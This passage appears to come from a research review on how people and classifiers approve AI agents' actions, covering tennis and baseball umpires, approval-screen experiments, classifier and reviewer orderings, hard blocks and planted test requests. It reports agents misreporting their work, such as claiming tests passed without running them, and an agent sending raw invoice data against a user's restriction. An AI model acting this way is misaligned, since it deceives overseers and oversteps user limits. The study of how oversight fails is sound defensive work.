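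The change was clearer for balls within 20 mm of the line. Umpires called 42.8% of them "in" without challenges and 49.0% with challenges. As a result, they made more mistakes on balls that were just out and fewer on balls that were just in. The share of wrong calls on balls up to 20 mm out rose from 25.0% to 33.5%.

This is a shift in the criterion, like the shift when targets are rare, but the likely cause here is what happens to the umpire after a mistake.

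Umpires' initial calls did get worse on the closest serves, with the error rate within 20 mm of the line rising from 32% to about 39%. Serves average 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots. The increase could reflect the new tendency to call balls in, or umpires could have been leaving the hardest calls to Hawk-Eye.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nearly all the matches without challenges were played before those with challenges, and the data don't identify the umpires. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed under both systems, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically reliable, though no single tournament accounted for it. A leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

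### Why umpires might prefer one mistake to another

Almog and colleagues think umpires changed their calls because being overruled is more unpleasant after a wrong "out" than after a wrong "in". An "out" call stops play, and the players can't resume the rally from the same position. If Hawk-Eye then shows the ball was in, the umpire has to choose between replaying the point and awarding it to the challenger, often in front of an angry player and crowd. A wrong "in" call lets play continue, and correcting it rarely requires that choice.

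The correction rates fit this account. Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of umpires' wrong "in" calls but only 22% of their wrong "out" calls, so by calling more balls in, umpires favored the mistake that was more likely to be corrected. If they had disliked all corrections equally, they would have had reason to call more balls out instead.

Learning is another possible explanation. Without challenges, umpires wrongly called balls out about one and a half times as often as they wrongly called them in, but the two mistakes were almost equally common with challenges. Umpires who learned from Hawk-Eye's rulings that many of their "out" calls were wrong might have made the same change without fearing embarrassment.

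Almog and colleagues examined how umpires' calls changed during a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, umpires became less likely to repeat that mistake on close balls. For each additional reversal, this reaction was about nine percentage points larger when the overturned call was a wrong "out" than when it was a wrong "in". This supports the idea that umpires especially dislike being corrected on an "out" call.

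But players choose which calls to challenge, and a challenge may affect an umpire even when Hawk-Eye upholds the call. When the researchers compared reversals with upheld challenges, both kinds of reversal were followed by a further change in the umpire's calls, but the difference between the two kinds was no longer statistically reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers used a model of umpires' attention to estimate that being overruled made umpires care 37% more about wrong "out" calls. That estimate assumes the psychological explanation is correct, and in the latest version they acknowledge that they can't distinguish that explanation from the alternatives with their data.

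Whatever its cause, the change in umpires' calls affects how much a later check helps. If umpires had not changed their calls and Hawk-Eye had corrected the same percentage of each kind of mistake, 10.2 wrong calls per 100 would have stood instead of 9.0. The umpires' response therefore left fewer mistakes standing. But if a wrong "in" call did ten times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the response would have reduced the benefit of Hawk-Eye by about 11%, because umpires now made more wrong "in" calls.

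Approving an agent's action is like calling a ball "in" because both let things continue. The worst outcome would be a check that pushed reviewers toward approval, as Hawk-Eye pushed umpires toward calling balls in. A human-first gate might instead push reviewers toward refusal. If the software checks only the actions a person has approved, it can expose wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, so a reviewer who dislikes being corrected would have reason to refuse more. That reason may be weak, though, because the correction appears on the reviewer's own screen, not in front of a crowd.

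### Baseball umpires and a new strike zone

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and calls a strike if it did and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and an automated system makes the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than four million calls from 2015 through August 2026, including 8,283 that players challenged.

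They measured where umpires drew the line between balls and strikes and how consistently they applied it. In 2026 the line moved inward, toward the automated zone, more than expected from the trend in earlier years. Consistency continued to improve along its existing trend. As in tennis, the prospect of correction seems to have changed umpires' criterion for a call more than their ability to judge.

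Umpires had been calling strikes on 41.9% of fastballs just outside the zone, and that fell to 25.0% in 2026. They also made the opposite mistake, calling balls on pitches just inside the zone. That rate barely changed for fastballs, at about 15%, but rose from 13.3% to 18.1% for changeups, which are slower. Moving the line inward prevented many wrong strikes, but it also produced more wrong balls on changeups.

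Baseball redefined the strike zone in the same season, so umpires may have been adapting to the new rule rather than to the prospect of being overruled. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition, but they can't fully separate the two changes because both affected every umpire at once.

Individual corrections had a short-lived effect. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game, mostly along the edge where the mistake had occurred. The effect of changing a strike to a ball was less certain. Neither effect was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, though a small one could have remained. This suggests that occasional corrections may not be enough to change how a person reviews an agent's actions from one day to the next.

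Umpires get this feedback only when a player challenges a call. If no one challenges a wrong call, it stands, and the umpire may never learn of the mistake. Software that checks every approval would correct people more consistently, but errors that it also missed would still go unnoticed unless something visibly went wrong.

### Advice and binding decisions

The radiologists and the umpires both decided first, but the machine had different powers afterwards. Suppose a person initially approves a share u of dangerous actions, and the software objects to a share c of those. If the objection is only advice, and the person heeds a share r of correct objections, the share of dangerous actions that go ahead is

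u × (1 − c × r).

If the software's objection is final, the share is

u × (1 − c).

For example, suppose u is 50% and c is 80%. If the machine's objection is binding, 10% of dangerous actions go ahead. If it is only advice, 30% go ahead when people heed it half the time (r = 50%), and 46% when they heed it one time in ten (r = 10%). These values of r are close to the shares of alerts that the German and the veterinary radiologists accepted. Those alerts included false alarms, which people should reject, so r was probably higher in both cases. Even so, good advice from software after a decision may prevent little harm if the person can dismiss it.

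A binding check avoids this problem, but it makes the software's false alarms final. This matters little in tennis because Hawk-Eye is nearly always right. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing system is highly accurate, since people can reasonably dispute a less reliable one. If the software wrongly blocks a developer's command, the developer will look for another way to run it, such as turning the check off.

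## Approval screens that show evidence without a verdict

Hawk-Eye and the veterinary software both gave an answer, whether or not the person had to accept it. Software can also collect the relevant facts before the reviewer decides and leave the judgment to them. For the migration command, such software would show that `make migrate` runs a Makefile entry that deletes three tables. It would not call the command safe or dangerous, so the developer would have no verdict to rely on.

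### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction, so reading the request more closely would not help, as with the uninformative command prompts in coding agents.

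The researchers designed a screen that shows the user's restriction at the top, in the user's own words, followed by the file's history and the exact transfer the agent proposes. Just above the buttons, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that statement, which come from a log of the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of them.

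The software still selects which earlier steps to highlight in the history as relevant, even though the statement doesn't say that the transfer breaks the rule. Reviewers might look only at those steps, as developers tended to look only at the lines GPT-4 had commented on.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested this screen against three others on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one screen to decide on 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The first screen, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth organized the same facts as the third around the consequence.

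| | Plain prompt | Exact action | Full log | Same facts, organized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median seconds per decision | 16.3 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Reported workload, from 0 to 100 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

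Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the software organized the same facts. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the second drop was an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Because the interval includes no effect, the study doesn't establish that organizing the facts made approvals safer. There is slightly better evidence that people decided faster with the organized facts, by about five seconds.

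The plain prompt may also look worse here than it would in practice. The first two screens left out the user's restriction, and the participants had not written it themselves. Someone who had just told an agent to send only summary totals would often remember the restriction, though perhaps not after an hour of other work.

The organized screen appeared to help least on requests whose danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the organized screen. That 23% is almost exactly the organized screen's overall rate, so the difference disappeared because people using the log did better than usual on these requests, which could easily be chance in so small a group. Hossain and colleagues instead treat the result as a weakness of the single statement, which may compress a long chain too much.

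A smaller study also kept the facts constant while changing how they were organized. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer*, had ten experienced reviewers judge proposed software changes from source fragments, from an organized ledger, and from a ledger that also traced connections. Nobody approved an unsafe change in any of the 60 responses. However, every change needed intervention, so a reviewer who refused everything would have had the same result. The cases were also too easy to reveal any difference between the three versions.

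### What the extra information costs

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, far more than a real user would see. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would approve a larger share of unsafe requests if they were rare. Even if people behaved as they did in the study, having fewer unsafe requests would change the balance between benefits and drawbacks.

Suppose ten in 1,000 requests are unsafe. Reviewers would approve between five and six of them with the plain prompt and between two and three with the organized screen. With the organized screen, they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests instead of 83 and, if the medians are a fair guide to the averages, spend nearly five more hours reading. Preventing three dangerous actions may well justify the extra refusals and reading time if those actions are irreversible, but few people would accept the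 same tradeoff for ordinary file edits.

People also won't refuse an action they don't mind, however clearly the screen describes it. Every prompt in Yan's experiment described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. People who reviewed every action still approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but they approved a public post saying that the user was traveling only 21% of the time. People probably gave some of these approvals because they thought the extra action was helpful, not because they failed to understand it.

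### Evidence compared with a verdict

None of the four screens included a verdict, so Hossain and colleagues' results can't show whether leaving one out helped. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this directly at Google DeepMind, but on fact-checking rather than agent actions. Their software searched the web for evidence about a sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether the sentence was accurate. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people.

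The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the software had low confidence. It judged only about 60% of them correctly.

| What people saw | Correct when the software's verdict was right | Correct when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably lower than with no help |

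Evidence alone helped people when the software's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the software's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but misled people when it was wrong. Withholding the verdict therefore gives up some of the help the software could provide, and that loss grows as the software gets better. It may still be worthwhile for an irreversible action, because people who saw the verdict would be most likely to follow the software when it mistakenly cleared something dangerous.

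In a later round with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, evidence no longer improved accuracy on these difficult sentences. Showing everything, including the verdict and the software's confidence, made accuracy worse than giving no help. Practice may make less difference when people approve an agent's actions, because a skilled fact-checker can find the same web pages without help, but even a skilled reviewer would not know what the agent had copied into `report.csv` an hour earlier.

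Another way to avoid a verdict is to present evidence for and against each option. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed this under the name "evaluative AI". In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that it led to better decisions than a recommendation with an explanation. People relied less on wrong advice, but also slightly less on good advice. Jain and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing people one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These people did no better or worse than people without help, and may have ignored both arguments.

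### When the summary is wrong

The consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' study were always correct. In real use, the software would sometimes fail to connect a file to its source, and the statement might then mention only that the recipient is approved. A reviewer could take that as clearance, as the medical students did when the prescribing software raised no alert. A wrong summary can therefore mislead people just as a wrong verdict does, even if it never calls the action safe.

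A worst-case calculation suggests how accurate the summaries need to be. Suppose people approve 24.2% of unsafe requests when the summary is correct and all of them when it is wrong. If x is the share of unsafe requests with wrong summaries, the organized screen loses its advantage over the full log when

0.242 × (1 − x) + x = 0.325,

which gives x = 11%. In a separate test without reviewers, the software behind the screen failed to identify 13 of 120 violations, also about 11%. It reported six of those as unknown, and the screen's design calls for showing such gaps, so a reviewer would have some warning. Not everybody would be fooled by the other seven either. Still, the margin is small, and Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include deliberately wrong summaries.

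The closest existing test is the third experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web agent had answered questions correctly, using both an ordinary trace, which listed the agent's steps with screenshots, and a redesigned display, which linked each of the task's requirements to the relevant step. The redesign also put a green check mark beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. People were faster and more confident with the redesign, but not meaningfully more accurate.

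| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average seconds to identify a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when rightly accepting an answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting an answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

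The redesign's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new display they were about equally sure of both. Doubt can be useful because it can prompt a reviewer to look again or ask a colleague. However, these figures come from only 12 people.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. Each mark is a small verdict placed among the evidence, and it rests on claims the agent supplied. In the researchers' previous experiment, which compared three ways of summarizing a trace, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, even though an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step incorrectly. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements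 and assumptions, though the tasks differed between designs.

Explanations can persuade people in the same way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), by contrast, explanations that pointed to passages in the source did not make people follow wrong advice more often, and people could compare the explanation with the passage. The researchers warn that such comparisons may be harder with longer or more complex documents. An agent's history can be long and complex.

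An agent's own account is a particularly poor source for such a summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the recorded actions in 5,115 sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But some claims had no recorded action to support them. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

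### Evidence that people have to look for

Evidence helps little if reviewers don't examine it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that displayed evidence for and against each option only on request. People made little use of it, and their decisions did not reliably improve. Kunar's students likewise looked at optional computer marks for only a third of the images.

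Making the evidence easier to explore may help. *HANSEL* (Nam, 2026) gave 14 people live copies of the web pages an agent had used, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. They checked the agent's work faster and reported less effort. As the redesigned trace showed, faster and easier checking doesn't guarantee better decisions.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when nobody gathers the evidence for them. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, reread the requirements or run their own examples.

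They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer time includes the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings, averaging 4.1 when they succeeded and 3.5 when they failed.

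The passing checks may have reassured people, but the study had no comparison group without checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) supports this possibility. It reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated test results as a guarantee of correct code.

Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the checks visibly failed. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately afterwards, but in only 1 of 11 when they had one task with correct code in between. The groups are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the gap is real, one task with correct code was enough to undo most of the caution that a failure had produced.

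## Ordering the checks on an irreversible action

A reviewer can become less cautious within a task or two, and one careless approval of an irreversible action can do permanent harm. A designer can add a classifier, a second person or a waiting period, in various orders. The counts from Anthropic's 1,053 testers give a rough idea of how much each arrangement would help.

### When adding software does harm

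Suppose an action runs only if both the software and a person approve it. As in the first section, s is the share of dangerous actions that the software misses, and h is the share of those that the person misses too. The share that gets through is s × h. Let a be the share that the same person would miss without the software. Adding the software makes things worse only if s × h is larger than a, which means

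h > a / s.

If the software misses no more than the person does, a / s is at least 1. Since h can't exceed 1, the software can't do harm, however careless the person becomes. This was the case for the circuit-board robot.

Weaker software can do harm. Take a reviewer who stops 80% of dangerous actions alone, and software that stops half of them. The pair does worse than the reviewer alone if the reviewer stops less than

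1 − (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.5) = 60%

of what the software missed. If the reviewer relaxes so much that this figure drops to 50%, a quarter of the dangerous actions get through instead of a fifth.

If the reviewer catches only a small share of the problems the software missed, that doesn't prove the reviewer became less careful, because those problems may be the hardest to catch. But if the reviewer judges every action as before, the software and reviewer together can't do worse than the reviewer alone, because the reviewer still stops everything they would have stopped without the software.

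In the prescribing experiment, medical students missed 49.1% of dangerous orders without software and 77.8% of the dangerous orders that the software failed to flag. If the alerts had been binding, the software would have needed to catch 1 − 0.491/0.778 = 37% of dangerous orders for the overall share missed to be the same as without it.

### Where the testers and the classifier both failed

Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, and the classifier evaluated the same commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed.

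| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |
| Share that testers stopped | 14.6% | 5.2% |

Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The testers were approving commands by hand, so they weren't relying on the classifier. The commands it missed were probably also harder for people to recognize.

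The table compares the arrangements on 10,000 hypothetical requests, of which 20 are dangerous (an invented rate). It covers two kinds of reviewer. One has the testers' catch rates. The other, also invented, stops 80% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocks and half of those it allows. Where two people review, their judgments are assumed to be independent. The number of prompts also depends on how often the classifier blocks safe commands, for which the table uses the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured in its employees' work with the launch version.

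| Arrangement | Prompts | Dangerous actions that go ahead, of 20: testers' care | Dangerous actions that go ahead, of 20: careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10,000 | 17.3 | 4.7 |
| Classifier alone | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Classifier, and a person may release any block | 58 | 17.4 | 5.8 |
| Classifier first, then a person; both must approve | 9,942 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Person first, then the classifier; both must approve | 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
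| Two people, no classifier; both must approve | up to 20,000 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| Classifier and two people; all must approve | up to 20,000 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

A person who is only as careful as the testers barely reduces the number of dangerous actions that get past the classifier, from 2.2 to 2.1. The number would have fallen to 1.9 if the person and the classifier had made their mistakes independently. A more careful person cuts the original 2.2 in half.

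The two orders that require both approvals have the same results because the table assumes the reviewer is equally careful in both, but in practice they may differ. A strict classifier that goes first removes 58 of 10,000 prompts, which saves the reviewer hardly any time. But it makes dangerous requests much rarer among those that remain, from one in 500 to about one in 4,500. Both the low-prevalence effect and automation bias could then lead the reviewer to miss more of them. If the reviewer goes first, dangerous requests stay at one in 500 and the review takes almost no extra time.

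Either way, nobody could review 10,000 prompts properly. At 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' organized screen, reviewing them would take 92 hours. If only irreversible actions need both approvals, and they make up 1% of requests, the review takes 55 minutes.

Software usually identifies the irreversible actions before any prompt appears, and it misses some. A rule that sorts commands by their text, for example, would probably treat `make migrate` as routine. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous actions that the classifier would miss don't reach the careful reviewer because of sorting errors. Then 1.3 of the 20 go ahead instead of 1.1. This increase is small, but it would be larger if the sorting step tends to miss the same actions as the classifier.

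### Letting a person release what the classifier blocked

Escalation does badly in the table. If the reviewer is equally careful in both setups, escalation is always at least as bad as having no classifier, because the reviewer can release dangerous actions the classifier stopped and never sees the ones it missed. Escalation can help only if people review flagged cases more carefully than ordinary ones.

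If k is the share of blocked dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses to release, the share of dangerous actions that goes ahead is

s + (1 − s)(1 − k).

With the classifier's miss rate of 11%, the results for 20 dangerous actions are as follows.

| Blocked dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses to release | Dangerous actions that go ahead, of 20 |
|---|---|
| 14.6% (the testers) | 17.4 |
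| 31% | 14.5 |
| 50% | 11.1 |
| 80% | 5.8 |
| 95% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 2.2 |

Escalation beats the testers' unaided review once k passes 15.3%, which would take only a slight increase in care. Beating a good reviewer, or coming close to the classifier alone, takes a much larger increase.

There is reason to expect some increase. The classifier would block about 18 of the 20 dangerous actions and 40 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so 31% of the actions it blocked would be dangerous, compared with 0.2% of all requests. A reviewer should be more alert when almost a third of the prompts involve a dangerous action than when one in 500 does.

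This estimate is shaky because it combines the classifier's catch rate in the testers' study with a false-block rate from an earlier version on different work. It also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If two in 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 20, only 4% of flagged actions would be dangerous, and the reviewer would soon learn that nearly every flag is a false alarm.

Airport screeners seem to react to flags this way. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019), in *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, gave screeners an automatic explosives detector and varied its reliability. How often the screeners obeyed an alarm depended most on the share of alarms that were correct. Many false alarms led them to disregard alarms in general, particularly for explosives without a detonator or other parts. Hügli and colleagues suggest that people match probabilities,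 so if about 30% of alarms are correct, they obey about 30% of them.

A reviewer who matched probabilities and couldn't tell true flags from false ones would refuse 31% of the dangerous actions in the example and let 14.5 go ahead. A developer can often do better by reading the command as well as the flag. But Yan's participants, who knew the assistant's task and saw a list in which 70% of requests were bad, approved nearly half of the bad ones.

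Escalation lets people approve harmless actions that would otherwise be blocked. At k = 80%, the reviewer lets through 3.6 extra dangerous actions while releasing at most 40 harmless ones, or at most 11 harmless actions for each dangerous one. That may be a fair tradeoff for file edits that the user can revert, but it is a poor one for deleting a database, especially since a false block usually does little harm. Anthropic says a false block typically leads to one retry, after which Claude finds another way to do the job.

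### Blocks that nobody can waive in the prompt

The simplest way to keep people from releasing dangerous actions is not to give them the option. Auto mode already does this for a few kinds of action, and an organization can add others.

A trading error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between blocks that people can override and blocks that they can't. A trader setting up a routine hedge typed the intended dollar amount into the field for the number of units, which created a $444 billion order, about 7,600 times the intended size. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the system raised 711 alerts. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. All the alerts appeared in one pop-up window, 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks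 without scrolling through them.

Automated systems stopped 95% of a Citi trader's mistaken order, according to *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters. Manual controls didn't catch the rest, and $1.4 billion of trades went through before the trader noticed and cancelled the order about ten minutes later. The FCA, a British financial regulator, fined Citi £27.8 million and found that Citi had no hard block that would have rejected the whole erroneous basket of shares.

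Binding blocks limited the damage where warnings did not, but they covered only parts of the order. They can also miss harm that an agent does through a series of permitted steps, like the agent that copied invoice rows into a report and then asked to send it. To prevent such harm, a binding block has to apply to the combined effect of the steps, which is harder to define than a forbidden command.

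Airport research also supports making alarms binding. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) had screeners from two international airports work without an explosives detector, with one whose alarms they could clear on screen, and with one whose alarms were final. The researchers concluded that the detectors would find more explosives and that airports should consider making the alarms final. Airport staff search a bag after a final alarm, so a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes. An agent's gate needs a similar next step, because otherwise a false block ends the task.

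The main weakness of a hard block is that users can bypass it. A Claude Code user can switch out of auto mode or run the command themselves, and then no classifier checks it. If users do this with a tenth of the blocked dangerous actions, four of the 20 dangerous actions go ahead instead of 2.2. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Hard blocks are therefore most useful for a short list of actions that are rarely legitimate, where false blocks won't lead people to turn the gate off.

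### A human decision before the verdict

For actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as deleting an old database, the designer can require approval from both a person and the classifier, and hide the classifier's verdict until the person has answered. That way, the person can't take a pass from the classifier as reassurance. People who have already committed to an answer tend to resist correction, as the veterinary radiologists did, but that matters little here because the classifier's block is final.

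The drawback of this order is that reviewers are prompted for every action of this kind, including those the classifier would have blocked anyway. They also get no warning about dangers they would otherwise miss, though the classifier then blocks those actions itself.

Hiding the verdict may help less than expected. In the last part of Cymek's two experiments, pairs found about 70% of the targets when the second inspector worked blind and 67% when they had seen marks until then. Cymek sees no obvious advantage for either method. But those inspectors had nothing else to do. Hiding the verdict may matter more for busy developers, as it did for people doing several jobs at once in the chemical plant.

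Reviewers who don't see the machine check's verdict can still be careless. Anthropic's testers saw no verdict and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Hiding the verdict can preserve the care a reviewer already takes, but it can't make a careless reviewer careful.

### A machine check between approval and execution

In another human-first arrangement, the software checks the exact command after the person approves it and just before it runs, which guards against changes in the meantime. If somebody edits the Makefile after the developer approves `make migrate`, this check can examine the new version, provided it reads the file. Auto mode has moved toward this by giving its classifier the current state of a code repository before running a command that could discard unsaved work there.

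The classifier's objections have to be binding for this to help much. If people were as careful as the testers, they would approve 17.3 of the 20 dangerous actions, and the classifier would object to 15.2 of those. If people could dismiss the objections and heeded half of the correct ones, 9.7 dangerous actions would go ahead. Binding objections would reduce that to 2.1. The classifier would also object to about 40 harmless actions, so only 28% of its objections would be correct, and people who had just approved the actions might dismiss most of the objections.

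This order can also fail in a less obvious way, because the approval itself can make the classifier more lenient. Auto mode's classifier tends to infer consent that the user hasn't given, and according to Anthropic it sometimes treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission. If the classifier counts a careless click as consent, s rises just when the person has failed, and the second check adds little protection. For irreversible actions, the classifier should assess the effects without being given the user's approval as input, or a fixed rule should apply regardless of what the user has agreed to.

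This also has a drawback. The classifier needs some evidence of what the user wants, because the same deletion can be an accident or the whole point of the task. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A reasonable compromise is to give the classifier the original request but not the approval click.

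The approval also has to belong to the action that runs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects a model to its tools, recommends matching each answer to one particular request, so that nobody can reuse it for another. When the user stops the agent, the software should withdraw every open request and refuse any answer that arrives later. Otherwise a late tap on a phone could approve something the user thought they had cancelled.

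### Time to cancel

A delay between approval and execution gives people a chance to notice a mistake that every check missed. It can also make an otherwise irreversible action partly reversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes, largely by how easily someone can reverse them. It classifies a trade within a cancellation window as partially reversible and a payment as irreversible.

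The Citigroup trader needed about ten minutes to notice the error. If the system had held the order that long before sending it to the market, the trader could have cancelled it before any trades took place. Nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but if the system had kept deleted data for a week, there would have been plenty of time to restore it.

How much a delay helps depends on whether anyone reviews the action during it. If both the classifier and the person must approve, and someone then cancels a third of the dangerous actions that got past them, 1.4 of the 20 dangerous actions go ahead instead of 2.1. If nobody reads the queue, the delay only slows the work. Delaying an urgent action, such as shutting down a compromised server, may do more harm than running it immediately. The agent also can't safely continue with any step that assumes the delayed action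 has already happened.

The designer also has to choose what happens when nobody responds in time. An action that goes ahead unless somebody objects depends on people watching, while one that lapses unless somebody confirms it is safer but easier to forget. For ordinary approval requests, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* holds that the software should never answer by itself while it is running. Four of the five agent programs tested in the paper wait indefinitely for an answer. Nothing runs during the wait, which is safe in a narrow sense, but people who are tired of stalled agents have a reason to choose a more permissive mode.

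### A second person

Adding a second reviewer helps a lot if both are careful, but very little otherwise. In the table, two careful reviewers without a classifier let 1.3 of the 20 dangerous actions through, compared with 4.7 for one. Two reviewers who are only as careful as the testers let 15 through. Matching the classifier would take 17 such reviewers in a row, each judging independently, so a second person can't replace software when approvals have become routine.

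A second human reviewer is most useful for commands that the classifier allowed. When a classifier and one careful reviewer are already in place, adding another reduces the dangerous actions from 1.1 to 0.6. This assumes that the second reviewer can notice the problem independently of the first. If both read the same uninformative prompt, the second is likely to miss what the first missed. Giving them different evidence would help more, for instance by showing one the command alongside the user's request and the other the files it would change.

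A second reviewer takes extra time, the action has to wait until that person is available, and a developer working alone has no one else to ask. Each reviewer may also check less carefully if they know the other will check. Cymek suggests feedback and individual accountability as remedies, and recording each person's decision separately makes both possible.

A version that takes less of reviewers' time sends only some approvals to a second person. Yu and colleagues, who found that approval of agents' code rose with reviewers' experience, suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of it. They also suggest a second inspection when one person approves many changes in a row. Such runs are informative in code review, where experienced reviewers approved 42% of changes, but much less so for permission prompts. If one request in 500 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer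 approves 100 in a row about 82% of the time. For an irreversible action, the second inspection has to happen before the action runs, because a later audit can't undo it.

### Planted test requests

All these estimates depend on how careful reviewers are, and a company can't learn that from its approval logs. It can find out by planting dangerous requests that look real, as airports do with images of weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the airport system adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener spots it, and gives feedback. Many countries require such tests. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few planted items must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work.

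The planted items also keep screeners in practice, because real threats are rare. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites earlier studies as evidence that the planted items improve screeners' vigilance and detection. This fits the laboratory finding that a burst of frequent targets with feedback raises detection.

The tests are reliable only if the fakes are realistic. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the planted items. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot fakes may do well on the tests but still miss real weapons.

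Several proposals would bring this method to AI agents:

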